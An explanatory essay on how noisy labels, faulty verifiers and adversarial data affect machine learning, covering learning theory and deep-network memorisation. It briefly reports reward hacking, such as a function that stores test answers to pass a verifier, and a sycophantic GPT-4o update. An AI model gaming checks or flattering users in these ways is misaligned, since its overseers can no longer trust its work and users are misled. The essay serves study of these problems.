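# Noisy Labels, Noisy Rewards and How Exact an Alignment Objective Must Be

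## The question and the terms it uses

Machine-learning systems learn from a training signal, which is any information about how well they did, such as a label on a photograph, a person's choice between two answers, or a score from a checking program. Part of that signal is usually wrong. People misread pictures and disagree about which answer is better, sensors fail, and checking programs have bugs. Theorists have studied learning from faulty examples since the 1980s, and the subject matters more now that developers use such signals to shape large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A network sometimes absorbs an error, meaning that it trains on the error but doesn't carry it over to new cases. It can also amplify an error, ending training with more of it, or with wider effects from it, than the signal contained.

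Suppose Ana and Ben each label 10,000 photographs as "cat" or "dog". Ana is careless and mislabels 30% of them at random, which is about 3,000 mistakes. Ben labels every black dog as a cat and gets everything else right. Black dogs make up 2% of the photographs, so he makes 200 mistakes. A company then trains one program on Ana's labels and another on Ben's. Ana made about fifteen times as many mistakes, but Ben's could still do more harm because they share a pattern that a program can learn. How much that pattern matters is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the training works, what kind of error is in the training signal, and what counts as harm.

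### How a signal trains a network

Ana and Ben supply labels for supervised learning. The program receives photographs paired with labels, guesses a label for each photograph, and adjusts its internal numbers so that its guesses match more often. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes the standard training method as a search for the rule, among all those the program could express, that contradicts the labels least often. Diochnos distinguishes a rule's risk, which is how often it differs from the true labels, from its disagreement rate, which is how often it differs from the labels on hand. The two are equal when the labels are clean. Training lowers the disagreement rate directly, and lowers the risk only to the extent that the two move together.

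Much of what developers want from a language model has no correct label. A user writes, "I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking," and the model could answer bluntly or warmly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual procedure. Developers show people pairs of replies, record which reply each person prefers, and fit a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a numerical score *r*. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

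exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)).

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by one point is preferred about 73% of the time. The language model, called the policy in this role, then writes new replies. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. People never rated most of these new replies, so a mistake in the original preferences can affect replies well beyond the pairs that contained it.

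For sums and computer programs, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, a program (or sometimes another model) that checks each output and issues a reward of 1 or 0. In one of Lambert's examples, the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and the verifier looks for 77. In another, the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier runs the function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that only stores those three answers would pass every test but fail on any other input, so its reward would be a false positive, a reward for a wrong output. A verifier that compares text character by character may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", which is a false negative.

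In GRPO, a common algorithm, the policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one of four attempts is right, the average is 0.25, so the update weights the right attempt by +0.75 and each wrong one by −0.25, before a rescaling step. If the verifier also passes one of the wrong attempts, a false positive, the average rises to 0.5 and that attempt gets +0.5, the same as the right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, points out that the method reinforces whatever the verifier accepts.

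Researchers disagree about how often this matters in practice. Lambert describes models as robust to over-optimisation on such checkable tasks, meaning that training does not lead them to score well while doing the task badly. But in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately put flaws into a verifier for arithmetic problems, and some of their training runs failed completely.

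### Specification error and its kinds

The intended objective is what the designers want the system to do or value. A specification error is any difference between that objective and the training signal, so Ana's slips and Ben's black dogs both count. Gupta and Joshi use the term more narrowly. When a language model grades medical answers against a rubric, they call a bad rubric a specification error and a wrong application of a good rubric a verifier error. The policy receives the same wrong score either way, but the distinction matters for repairs because a better grader cannot fix a bad rubric.

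*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar distinction for problems with an answer key, between errors in the key and errors in the checker, the program that compares answers with the key. The paper treats checker errors as an engineering problem that developers can often fix, and wrong keys as the persistent problem. Checkers look harder to fix in Gupta and Joshi's catalogue, which includes language-model judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon.

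What an error depends on gives a more useful classification than where it came from.

Ana's slips are random errors. Given the true answer, her chance of making a mistake doesn't depend on the photograph or on anything the learner does. The older literature, including the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), calls the simplest kind symmetric or uniform noise. Under this kind of noise, every label has the same chance of being flipped, and each wrong class is equally likely to replace the right one.

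Class-dependent error occurs at different rates for different true answers. Email users leave much junk mail unmarked but seldom mark a genuine letter as junk, so "not junk" is a much less reliable label than "junk". If every piece of junk is equally likely to go unmarked, the error is still random in Egashira and colleagues' sense, because nothing about the message except its true class affects the chance of a mistake. Diochnos's taxonomy is stricter and reserves "completely at random" for errors whose probability doesn't depend on the true class either.

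With input-dependent error, the chance of a wrong label also depends on the particular item. A smudged 4, for example, is easier to mistake for a 9 than a clear one. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produce such mistakes deliberately by degrading images in steps and having a pool of classifiers label each version. This lets them trace a wrong label to its cause. As grain thickens the strokes of a handwritten 4, the open top closes into a loop and 9 becomes the plausible label. As contrast drops in a photograph of a dog, the fur and snout disappear, leaving a silhouette that could be a black cat's. In 2020 the survey of noisy labels reported that researchers had done little work on this kind of error because it is hard to model. Islam and colleagues now offer 90 benchmark settings for it.

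Errors of this sort are systematic, meaning that they depend on some property of the input or the output, so they recur in a pattern. Ben's errors are systematic, and so are the faults of many real verifiers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a set of software tests already in use and measures, task by task and before any training, where the tests accept wrong programs. Nobody introduced these faults on purpose, and a fault in one task's tests is still there each time the policy returns to that task.

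An adversarial error is introduced by someone who wants the learner to fail or to learn something false, such as a restaurant owner who buys five-star reviews. Crowdsourced labels carry the same risk. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) objects that the class-dependent and input-dependent models assume a single process produces all the labels, when many workers of uneven reliability produce them, a few perhaps hostile. Diochnos distinguishes malicious noise, where chance decides which examples the adversary may tamper with, from poisoning, where the adversary has more power and chooses the examples, up to a fixed limit. Leslie Valiant, who founded this branch of learning theory, proposed a version of malicious noise in 1985. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) ranks malicious noise among the hardest settings for a learner and calls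 random label noise relatively benign.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on the learner as well as the verifier, and it doesn't require an adversary. For example, a teacher who passes any essay longer than five pages will soon receive long essays. Egashira and colleagues built an equivalent verifier, which accepts any output containing a chosen word. A teacher who passes every essay written in Latin makes the same kind of error, but it does no harm in a class where nobody knows Latin.

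This kind of error is more closely tied to reinforcement learning than the others are. Ana's and Ben's labels are fixed before training starts, so training can't change how many of them are wrong. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the outputs that the verifier scores. Egashira and colleagues note that the rate of systematic errors can therefore rise or fall as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them, while the rate of random errors stays the same throughout training. A verifier that errs on 2% of outputs on the first day may err on far more by the last, even if the verifier itself doesn't change.

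### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divides the problem of getting a system to do what its designers intend into two parts. Outer alignment holds when the behavior that the training signal scores highly is what the designers intend, and inner alignment holds when the trained system pursues what the signal scores highly.

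In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model caused what looks like an outer failure, a mismatch between the score used in training and the behaviour intended. The updated model was extremely flattering, and told one user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert suggests that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to support and too little to accuracy.

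Hubinger and colleagues illustrate an inner failure with a maze. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both earn full reward in training, so the reward does not favour either one. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may then walk competently to a red object instead of a door, even though the reward contained no error. The 2019 definition covers only trained systems that themselves search for ways to meet a goal, but many writers now apply the term to any trained system whose behaviour departs from what the training signal scored.

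The same mismatch between a training signal and the resulting system can also help. For example, a program can learn what dogs look like from Ana's labels without learning her mistakes.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human preferences, is among the critics of the division between outer and inner alignment. He has said that one cannot in general point to a system's outer part and its inner part. In an interview quoted in Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he says the terms fit best where designers first build an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that adopts it.

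Designers who cannot state or measure exactly what they want may still get it from a roughly correct training signal if networks can learn well despite a good deal of error. But such a signal may fail if some small errors persist or grow during training, in which case designers need to know which errors those are.

The hope for the milder case goes back at least to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed learning a reward function from human feedback and then training an agent on it. They assumed that a machine could learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy", and that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They did not put a figure on "sufficiently", but they observed that the tolerable amount of misalignment varies with how capable the agent is. They noted that greater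 capability could make surprising behaviour more likely or make the agent better at avoiding unsafe situations. Turner goes further and argues that the signal need not mirror the goal.

### What it means to tolerate an error

Researchers report that a learner "tolerates" noise on at least three different grounds, and results on one say little about the others.

Final accuracy against the truth is the most natural measure, but it is easy to get wrong because the test data often contains the same errors as the training data. A program that learned from Ana's labels to tell cats from dogs perfectly would appear to score 70% on a fresh batch of her labels. A program that copied Ben exactly would score 100% on a fresh batch of his, while getting every black dog wrong. The equivalent mistake in reinforcement learning is to judge a model by the reward the verifier gives. Egashira and colleagues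 track both that reward and what they call the oracle reward, the score a perfect verifier would have given. They work on arithmetic partly because a perfect verifier exists there.

A learner may also reach the same accuracy but need more examples or more training to get there. Egashira and colleagues call this delay, and distinguish it from a plateau, where true performance improves but settles at a lower level, and from collapse, where it eventually falls. A delay and a plateau can look identical in a short run. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning but also lower final accuracy under a fixed training budget, so two laboratories that ran the same experiment for different lengths of time could disagree about whether the noise did lasting damage. Delay is also expensive when it means collecting ten times as many judgements from cancer specialists, though ten times as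 many cat photographs may be cheap.

Worst-case behaviour is the hardest of the three to measure, because an average can hide it. The program that copied Ben is right on 98% of Ben's mix of photographs but never right about a black dog, so it would be close to useless at an animal shelter that houses mostly black dogs. The standard guarantee in learning theory addresses this concern. As Diochnos states it, the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of inputs, including any that a critic constructs to make the learner fail. Diochnos also describes an adversary who makes the standard recipe produce a catastrophically bad rule with a fairly modest number of corruptions. In reinforcement learning, bad cases can arise without an adversary. The policy produces more of whatever scored well, so an output that was rare when training began can be most of what the policy writes by the end.

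## How much error learning theory allows

A program can learn to tell cats from dogs perfectly from enough of Ana's labels, but it can't learn from any number of Ben's that black dogs are dogs. Theorists have calculated how much error of each kind a learner can tolerate. With two possible labels, the limit is just under 50% if the errors are random. If an adversary chooses the errors, the limit is roughly the error rate that the designers will accept in the finished program.

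### Random flips

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) explain the random case with a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During training the official searches every traveller, records who was smuggling, and looks for a rule based on traits such as hairstyle and nervousness. The official might accept a rule that is wrong 20% of the time, but want to be 98% sure that training will produce one at least that good. Theorists call learning to this kind of standard probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

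If the searches never err, the official can keep any rule that fits every traveller so far. A rule with an error rate above *e* has less than a (1 − *e*)^*m* chance of fitting *m* travellers, so the official soon eliminates bad rules. With 1,000 candidate rules, about 55 searches are enough. But a single overlooked stash can make the official discard the correct rule, because that rule no longer fits the search results.

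Angluin and Laird instead choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Suppose each search gives the wrong result with probability *h*, independently of the others. The correct rule then disagrees with the records at rate *h*. A rule that is wrong about a fraction *d* of travellers disagrees with the records at the rate

*d*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *d*)*h* = *h* + *d*(1 − 2*h*).

The first term covers travellers whom the rule gets wrong and the search gets right, and the second covers the reverse. As long as *h* is below 50%, every wrong rule is expected to disagree with more labels than the correct rule does. At Ana's rate, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 34%. At *h* = 50%, all rules disagree equally often, and the labels carry no information.

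Noise multiplies the gap between good and bad rules by 1 − 2*h*. Halving a gap quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it, so the sample size grows as 1/(1 − 2*h*)².

| Flip rate *h* | Gap, as a share of the noise-free gap | Multiple of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 |

A task that takes 1,000 clean labels would take around 25,000 at a 40% flip rate and 100,000 at 45%. A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this increase. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, compare the information a learner needs to identify the right rule with the information one noisy label can supply. Their upper limit on what each label supplies shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2*h*)² as the flip rate *h* approaches one half.

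The official doesn't need to know *h* in advance. The correct rule has the lowest expected rate of disagreement with the records, and that rate is *h*, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates is an estimate of *h*. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with an upper bound of 1/4 on *h*, tests it on fresh examples, and raises it to 3/8, then 7/16, and so on until a bound passes.

### Why averaging removes some errors and not others

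Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too heavy, and each reading also wobbles at random by about 3 kg either way. The average of 100 readings has a random error of about 0.3 kg, and the average of 10,000 has one of about 0.03 kg. Both averages are still 2 kg too heavy. In general, the mean squared error of an average of *n* independent readings is

bias² + variance/*n*,

and more data reduces only the second term.

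The same is largely true of labels. If three people as careless as Ana label the same photograph independently, their majority vote is wrong 21.6% of the time, compared with 30% for one person. With 25 such people, it is wrong less than 2% of the time. But 25 people who share Ben's belief about black dogs will all agree on the wrong label, and so will 25 careful people who follow the same mistaken instructions. A learning program rarely gets 25 labels for one photograph, but it can get the same effect by pooling the labels of similar photographs.

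Random flips bias the average label towards zero. If "dog" counts as +1 and "cat" as −1, Ana's labels for a dog average +0.4 instead of +1 at a 30% flip rate. The average keeps the correct sign as long as the flip rate *h* is below one half, which is enough for classification. Dividing the average by 1 − 2*h* recovers the original value. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* applies the same correction to frequencies. If a property that depends on the label holds in a fraction *p* of examples with correct labels, it appears to hold in a fraction *h* + (1 − 2*h*)*p* with noisy labels. At a 30% flip rate, an observed frequency of 58% means a true frequency of 70%.

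The chapter uses this formula to make a family of algorithms tolerate noise. One standard method for learning a list of conditions discards a condition after a single example contradicts it, so one bad label can permanently eliminate a correct condition. The method tolerates noise if it first uses a large sample to estimate how often each condition fails. Any problem that a program can learn efficiently from such estimates alone remains efficiently learnable at every flip rate below one half.

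### More than two classes

With more classes a learner can survive much more random error, because the wrong labels split their votes. Suppose there are *K* classes and a labeller errs with probability *h*, choosing each of the *K* − 1 wrong labels equally often. The right label appears with probability 1 − *h* and each wrong one with probability *h*/(*K* − 1). The right label is therefore the most common when

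1 − *h* > *h*/(*K* − 1), which is the same as *h* < (*K* − 1)/*K*.

The limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. If a labeller sorting ten kinds of animal is wrong 80% of the time, horses still get the label "horse" in 20% of cases and each of the other nine labels in about 9%.

Some inputs are ambiguous even with perfect labelling, and the argument covers them too. If class *k* is correct with probability *p*ₖ for a given input, its noisy label appears with probability

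*q*ₖ = *h*/(*K* − 1) + (1 − *hK*/(*K* − 1)) *p*ₖ.

Below the limit, the noise multiplies every *p*ₖ by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so the most likely class stays the most likely.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses this ordering to prove that a suitable neural network trained on noisy labels approaches the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on the true labels, provided the noise is uniform and its rate is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. The network needs no correction for the noise and no estimate of its rate.

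A network is suitable if it is *L*₁-consistent, meaning its estimates of the label probabilities converge to the true ones, on average over inputs, as the data grows without limit. Earlier theorems establish this for certain networks with fewer adjustable numbers than training examples. A later theorem extends it to some larger networks, if the designers choose the starting point, step size and number of training steps correctly. That theorem does not cover networks in general, and it gives no figure for any particular amount of data. Priebe and colleagues didn't enforce the condition in their image experiments, but accuracy still fell only slowly until the noise neared the limit.

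Some learners fail even under uniform flips. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, simulated two overlapping clouds of points, one holding 90% of the points, and flipped 30% of the labels. The lowest possible error was 7.0%. Two flexible methods, nearest-neighbour voting and the support vector machine, came close to it as the data grew. Linear discriminant analysis, which computes a dividing line from the size and average position of each class, had done especially well with clean labels, but with flipped labels its error stayed higher however much data it had.

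### Errors chosen by an adversary

In Valiant's malicious noise model, each example has a fixed chance of falling under the control of an adversary, who can replace both its input and its label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below *e* unless the adversary controls less than *e*/(1 + *e*) of the examples. That limit is about 9.1% for 90% accuracy and just under 1% for 99% accuracy. It holds even with unlimited data and computing power, and for almost any set of candidate rules.

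The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose 1% of cats and 1% of dogs appear only as silhouettes, with either pointed or round ears. Under rule A, the pointed-eared silhouettes are cats and the round-eared ones are dogs, and under rule B the labels are swapped. If rule A is true, 10,000 correctly labeled cat photographs contain 9,900 clear cats and 100 pointed-eared silhouettes, and the adversary adds 100 round-eared silhouettes labeled "cat". If rule B is true, the correctly labeled photographs contain 9,900 clear cats and 100 round-eared silhouettes, and the adversary adds 100 pointed-eared ones labeled "cat".

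The learner receives the same 10,100 "cat" photographs either way, and the adversary treats the dogs similarly, so the learner cannot tell from the data which rule is true. Whatever it decides about silhouettes, it gets at least 1% of the cats or 1% of the dogs wrong in one of the two situations. The adversary needs only 100 photographs in every 10,100, or 0.99%, because it uses all of them on cases where the rules differ. Random flips at the same rate would mislabel about one silhouette in a hundred, and the learner could identify the true rule from the other 99.

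Kearns and Li also show that, with a finite set of rules and enough data, a learner can reach a target error of *e* by choosing a rule with close to the fewest disagreements with the data, as long as the adversary controls less than *e*/4 of the examples. The tolerable noise rate is therefore proportional to the target error. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the noise rate as essentially a floor on the error in several adversarial models, whereas random flips allow arbitrarily high accuracy.

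Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, shows that the lowest error a learner can guarantee is halved if it may give random answers in doubtful cases. A program that tosses a coin for each silhouette is wrong about half of them under either rule, while a fixed answer may be wrong about all of them. When malicious errors occur at rate *h*, the lowest guaranteed error falls from *h*/(1 − *h*) to half of that. Blanc finds the same halving against an adversary who can look through the finished dataset and change any labels up to a fraction *h*. For example, if one kind of photograph makes up 2% of the data, the adversary can flip half of its labels by changing only 1% of the dataset. A fixed answer may then be wrong on the whole 2%, while a coin toss is wrong on 1%.

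### Errors that depend on the class or the input

Most real labelling errors are neither uniform nor malicious. Annotators may, for example, confuse wolves only with huskies. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) reports that if the errors for each class fall equally on *s* wrong labels, the right label stays the most common up to an error rate of *s*/(*s* + 1). With ten classes, the limit is 90% if the errors are spread over all nine wrong labels and 50% if they all go to one.

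Unequal error rates cause trouble in ambiguous cases well before that limit. Suppose email users leave 30% of their junk unmarked and wrongly mark 5% of their genuine mail as junk. Blatant junk is safe, because 70% of it gets the right label. But consider a borderline type of message, 60% of which is junk. The share that users mark as junk is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44%.

A filter that learns these labels perfectly will let such messages through, although blocking them would be right more often.

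Cannings and colleagues work out exactly when the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. Let *a* be the rate at which junk gets the wrong label and *b* the rate for genuine mail, both of which may vary from message to message. The sum *a* + *b* must be below 1. In addition, no message's true probability of being junk may lie between 1/2 and

1/2 + (*a* − *b*) / (2(1 − *a* − *b*)).

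In the example, the filter in effect blocks a message only when the chance that it should be blocked is above the upper value of about 69%. The more messages fall in the range, the worse the filter performs. The range disappears when *a* and *b* are equal and below one half, even if their shared value varies between messages.

Someone who knows the two rates can correct for the noise. Subtracting 0.05 from 44% and dividing by 0.65 recovers the true 60%. This is why *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires *a* + *b* < 1 at every input, not just on average, so that the label always carries some information. Designers seldom know the rates, though. Ignoring them can raise the error to as much as 2.25 times the lowest achievable error in this example, according to a formula that Priebe and colleagues take from earlier work by Gábor Lugosi.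 A 4% error could therefore become 9%.

An average error rate can be even more misleading when errors depend on the input. Angluin and Laird give an example, restated here as a customs problem with two kinds of traveller. Everyone is a smuggler, but searches fail for 60% of the first kind, who make up a tenth of the traffic, and for 48% of the second. The overall failure rate is below one half, at 49.2%, and the correct rule disagrees with that share of the records. A rule that clears only the first kind disagrees with 47.2%, so an official who picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will adopt it. For inputs with one definite answer, the right label has to be in the majority at each input. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) confirms that, in this case, noise that depends only on the input leaves the best rule unchanged. For example, smudged digits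 do little lasting harm if most annotators still read each one correctly.

Ben fails that test on every black dog. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) analyse such cases by dividing the inputs into those where the noisy labels favour the right answer and those where they favour a wrong one. More data removes the extra error in the first group, though slowly where the labels favour the right answer only slightly. It doesn't help in the second group. A program that trusts Ben's labels is wrong on 2% of the photographs. If it could identify the suspect ones, it could guess on those and be wrong on 1%. Zhu and colleagues prove that, without that information, training as if the labels were clean is close to the best that any method can guarantee.

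Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar conclusion for two classes. Without some clean data or strong assumptions, a learner's unavoidable error in the worst case is proportional to the average noise rate. An honest labeller who systematically mislabels certain kinds of example can therefore cause error of the same order as an adversary.

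The damage a blind spot does depends on where it falls. Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on artificial clusters of points and flipped the labels of the clearest examples, those farthest from any boundary between classes. Accuracy fell significantly when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, although the same kind of network had withstood far higher rates of uniform noise.

### What the guarantees leave out

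All these theorems concern average accuracy on the distribution that supplied the training examples. Angluin and Laird acknowledge that the official's rule might not apply to "customs traffic elsewhere in the country". Kearns and Li point out that a learner can ignore examples it is very unlikely to see in training, because they add almost nothing to its error.

A rule can therefore meet its guarantee and still fail where the rare cases are common, as the program that copied Ben would fail at the animal shelter. All mistakes also count equally, so missing a bomb adds no more to the average than missing an undeclared bottle of whisky.

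Gentile and Helmbold study learning when the distribution drifts slowly during training and the learner is tested on the final distribution. Above a certain speed of drift, no learner can succeed, however many examples it has. Their bound on that speed falls as the flip rate rises, because a learner needs more examples when labels are noisier, and the older ones go out of date while it collects them.

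Even with enough data, the best-fitting rule can be hard to find. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples is NP-complete even for some very simple sets of rules, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Practical training methods use an easier goal, and the bounds for the best-fitting rule don't automatically apply to the rules they find.

Reinforcement learning departs furthest from the theorems' assumptions because each policy update changes the data distribution, so theorists need separate results for corrupted rewards.

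## Memorising wrong labels while learning the right rule

With enough of Ana's labels, Angluin and Laird's method of picking the rule with the fewest disagreements finds the right rule. A large neural network undermines that method because it can memorise each of Ana's 3,000 mistakes and finish training in agreement with all 10,000 labels. The rule that fits best is then no longer the right one. Such a network is often still useful on new photographs, and researchers have spent a decade working out why, and what harm the memorised mistakes do.

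### Fitting labels that carry no information

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to all 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They trained a network with about 1.65 million adjustable numbers, or 33 per photograph. It learned all the random labels but was right on only 9.8% of new photographs, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted its training set perfectly, and it was right on about 86% of new photographs. Another network learned 95.2% of a set of random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

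The networks took only modestly longer to learn the random labels than the true ones, and they could also fit random labels on images made of random pixels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples, each described by *d* measurements, with 2*n* + *d* adjustable numbers.

The result troubled theorists because they had usually explained a learner's success on new cases by the limits on what it could fit. A rule from a small set is unlikely to agree with 50,000 labels by luck, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a network that can fit any 50,000 labels. The usual safeguards against memorising didn't explain the network's success either, since its accuracy on new photographs fell only from 89% to 86% without them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that an explanation has to involve more than the network's design,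 for instance the data or the training algorithm's tendency to find some rules rather than others. It doesn't take the experiments to show that deep networks fail on new cases. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the question as a puzzle.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on labels with levels of corruption between fully true and fully random. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, and their error on new photographs rose steadily towards the 90% that guessing gives. They still learned from whatever information the labels contained, but memorising the rest made them less accurate on new photographs.

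### Patterns first, exceptions later

The order in which a network learns explains part of this. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network 100 times from different starting points, with a single pass through the data each time. With real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and many others wrong in nearly every run. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. The easy real examples presumably shared simple patterns that the network learned quickly in every run.

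Arpit and colleagues then randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, and fell as it fitted the rest. The network's rule also became more complex as training went on, so that a change to the pixels too small to see would alter its answer on more images.

The network tends to learn the common pattern first because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. Suppose 100 photographs show cats and Ana has labelled 30 of them "dog". Under the usual training method, each photograph pushes the network's "cat" score up or down by the gap between its label and the probability the network currently gives to "cat". At the start that probability is about 50%, so the 70 correct labels push the score up by 0.5 each, a total of 35, and the 30 wrong ones push it down by a total of 15. The network therefore learns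 to count the features cats share as evidence for "cat", even in the mislabelled photographs.

When the probability reaches 70%, the upward push from the 70 correct labels equals the downward push from the 30 wrong ones, since 70 × 0.3 and 30 × 0.7 are both 21. Features that all cats share can't improve the fit any further, but features that distinguish one photograph from another still can, such as a patch of carpet or an odd shadow. A network with enough of these can memorise the labels by lowering the probability for the 30 mislabelled photographs and raising it for the other 70.

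*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves that both stages occur even in a linear classifier, provided each example has nearly as many measurements as there are examples. It also reports them in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels reassigned at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class of many mislabelled photographs, but it later switched to the wrong labels.

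The obvious remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that was most accurate on held-out examples. The held-out labels can be noisy too, as long as the errors are random, because a better rule still disagrees with fewer of them. Liu and colleagues instead added a term to the training objective that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels reassigned, this raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2%, and with 80% reassigned, from 53.8% to 73.9%. The gain was smaller, from 69.1% to 72.9%, on a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, where the labels came from the surrounding text and an estimated 38.5% were wrong. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also slows memorisation without much harm to learning from real data.

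Networks don't always fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They made some of the training answers wrong and used the entire training set for every update instead of the usual small batches. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones, as did a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Liu and Lu suggest that under this kind of training a mislabelled example can have a stronger effect than a correct one. Early stopping therefore depends on using a training method that fits the correct labels first.

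### How far a memorised mistake reaches

A network trained to the end memorises the wrong labels, and the harm depends on how many new cases each one affects. The same is true of a line drawn through every point on a graph when most of the points follow a smooth curve but a few are misplaced. The line can follow the curve and add a tiny spike at each misplaced point. It can instead join neighbouring points with straight segments, so that a misplaced point also pulls the line off the curve on either side. It can also be a single polynomial, which may swing wildly between the points.

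Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, name the three outcomes and define them by what happens to the error on new cases as the training data grows without limit:

- In benign overfitting, it approaches the lowest error that any rule could achieve.
- In tempered overfitting, it settles above that level but below the error of random guessing.
- In catastrophic overfitting, it approaches the error of random guessing, which is 1 − 1/*K* for *K* classes.

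A program that gives each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph is an example of the tempered kind. Trained on Ana's labels, it would mislabel about 30% of new photographs however many she labelled, because about 30% of them would have a mislabelled nearest neighbour. Each wrong label would affect only the new photographs most similar to that training photograph, but these errors would add up. If the 25 most similar training photographs all showed the same kind of animal, a vote among their labels would remove most of the error.

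Fully trained networks behave more like the first program than the second. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles after flipping some of the labels. Error on new images rose with the flip rate, and more data didn't remove the increase. On photographs of house numbers, the error settled at a level that rose almost linearly with label noise, by about one percentage point for each extra point of noise. When Mallinar and colleagues stopped training the same kind of network early, its error approached zero as the data grew, even when many labels were wrong.

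Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found the same match between training and test error rates within a single kind of animal. They relabelled 30% of the cats in CIFAR-10 as "object", which made only 3% of all the labels wrong, and trained a network to fit every label. The network then called about 30% of new cats objects, and its answers on other animals barely changed. Most cats still had the right label, so a program that followed the majority would have got every cat right. The network instead reproduced the errors at about the rate it had seen in training. This is less comforting than the result Priebe and colleagues proved for suitable networks.

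Whether overfitting is benign or tempered depends partly on how crowded the examples are. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) studies a simple task in which the right answer is always "yes" but a fraction *p* of the training labels say "no". When each input is a single number, the examples lie along a line. Occasionally five neighbours in a row have the wrong label, and any fully trained network of the kind studied must output "no" somewhere between them. Such runs occur at a rate of about *p*⁵, so the error can't fall below some fixed multiple of *p*⁵. Under a stronger assumption about where training ends up, the error is proportional to *p* itself.

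When each input consists of very many numbers, or dimensions, randomly chosen examples are all far apart. A network can then fit a wrong label without changing its output where new examples are likely to fall. Kornowski and colleagues proved that the network's error on new examples shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. The proof relies on each artificial neuron having an adjustable constant, without which overfitting can be catastrophic even on this task. The proof also requires the number of dimensions to grow with the number of examples. Mallinar and colleagues object that this assumption, common in proofs of benign overfitting, is unrealistic, because collecting more photographs doesn't add pixels to each one.

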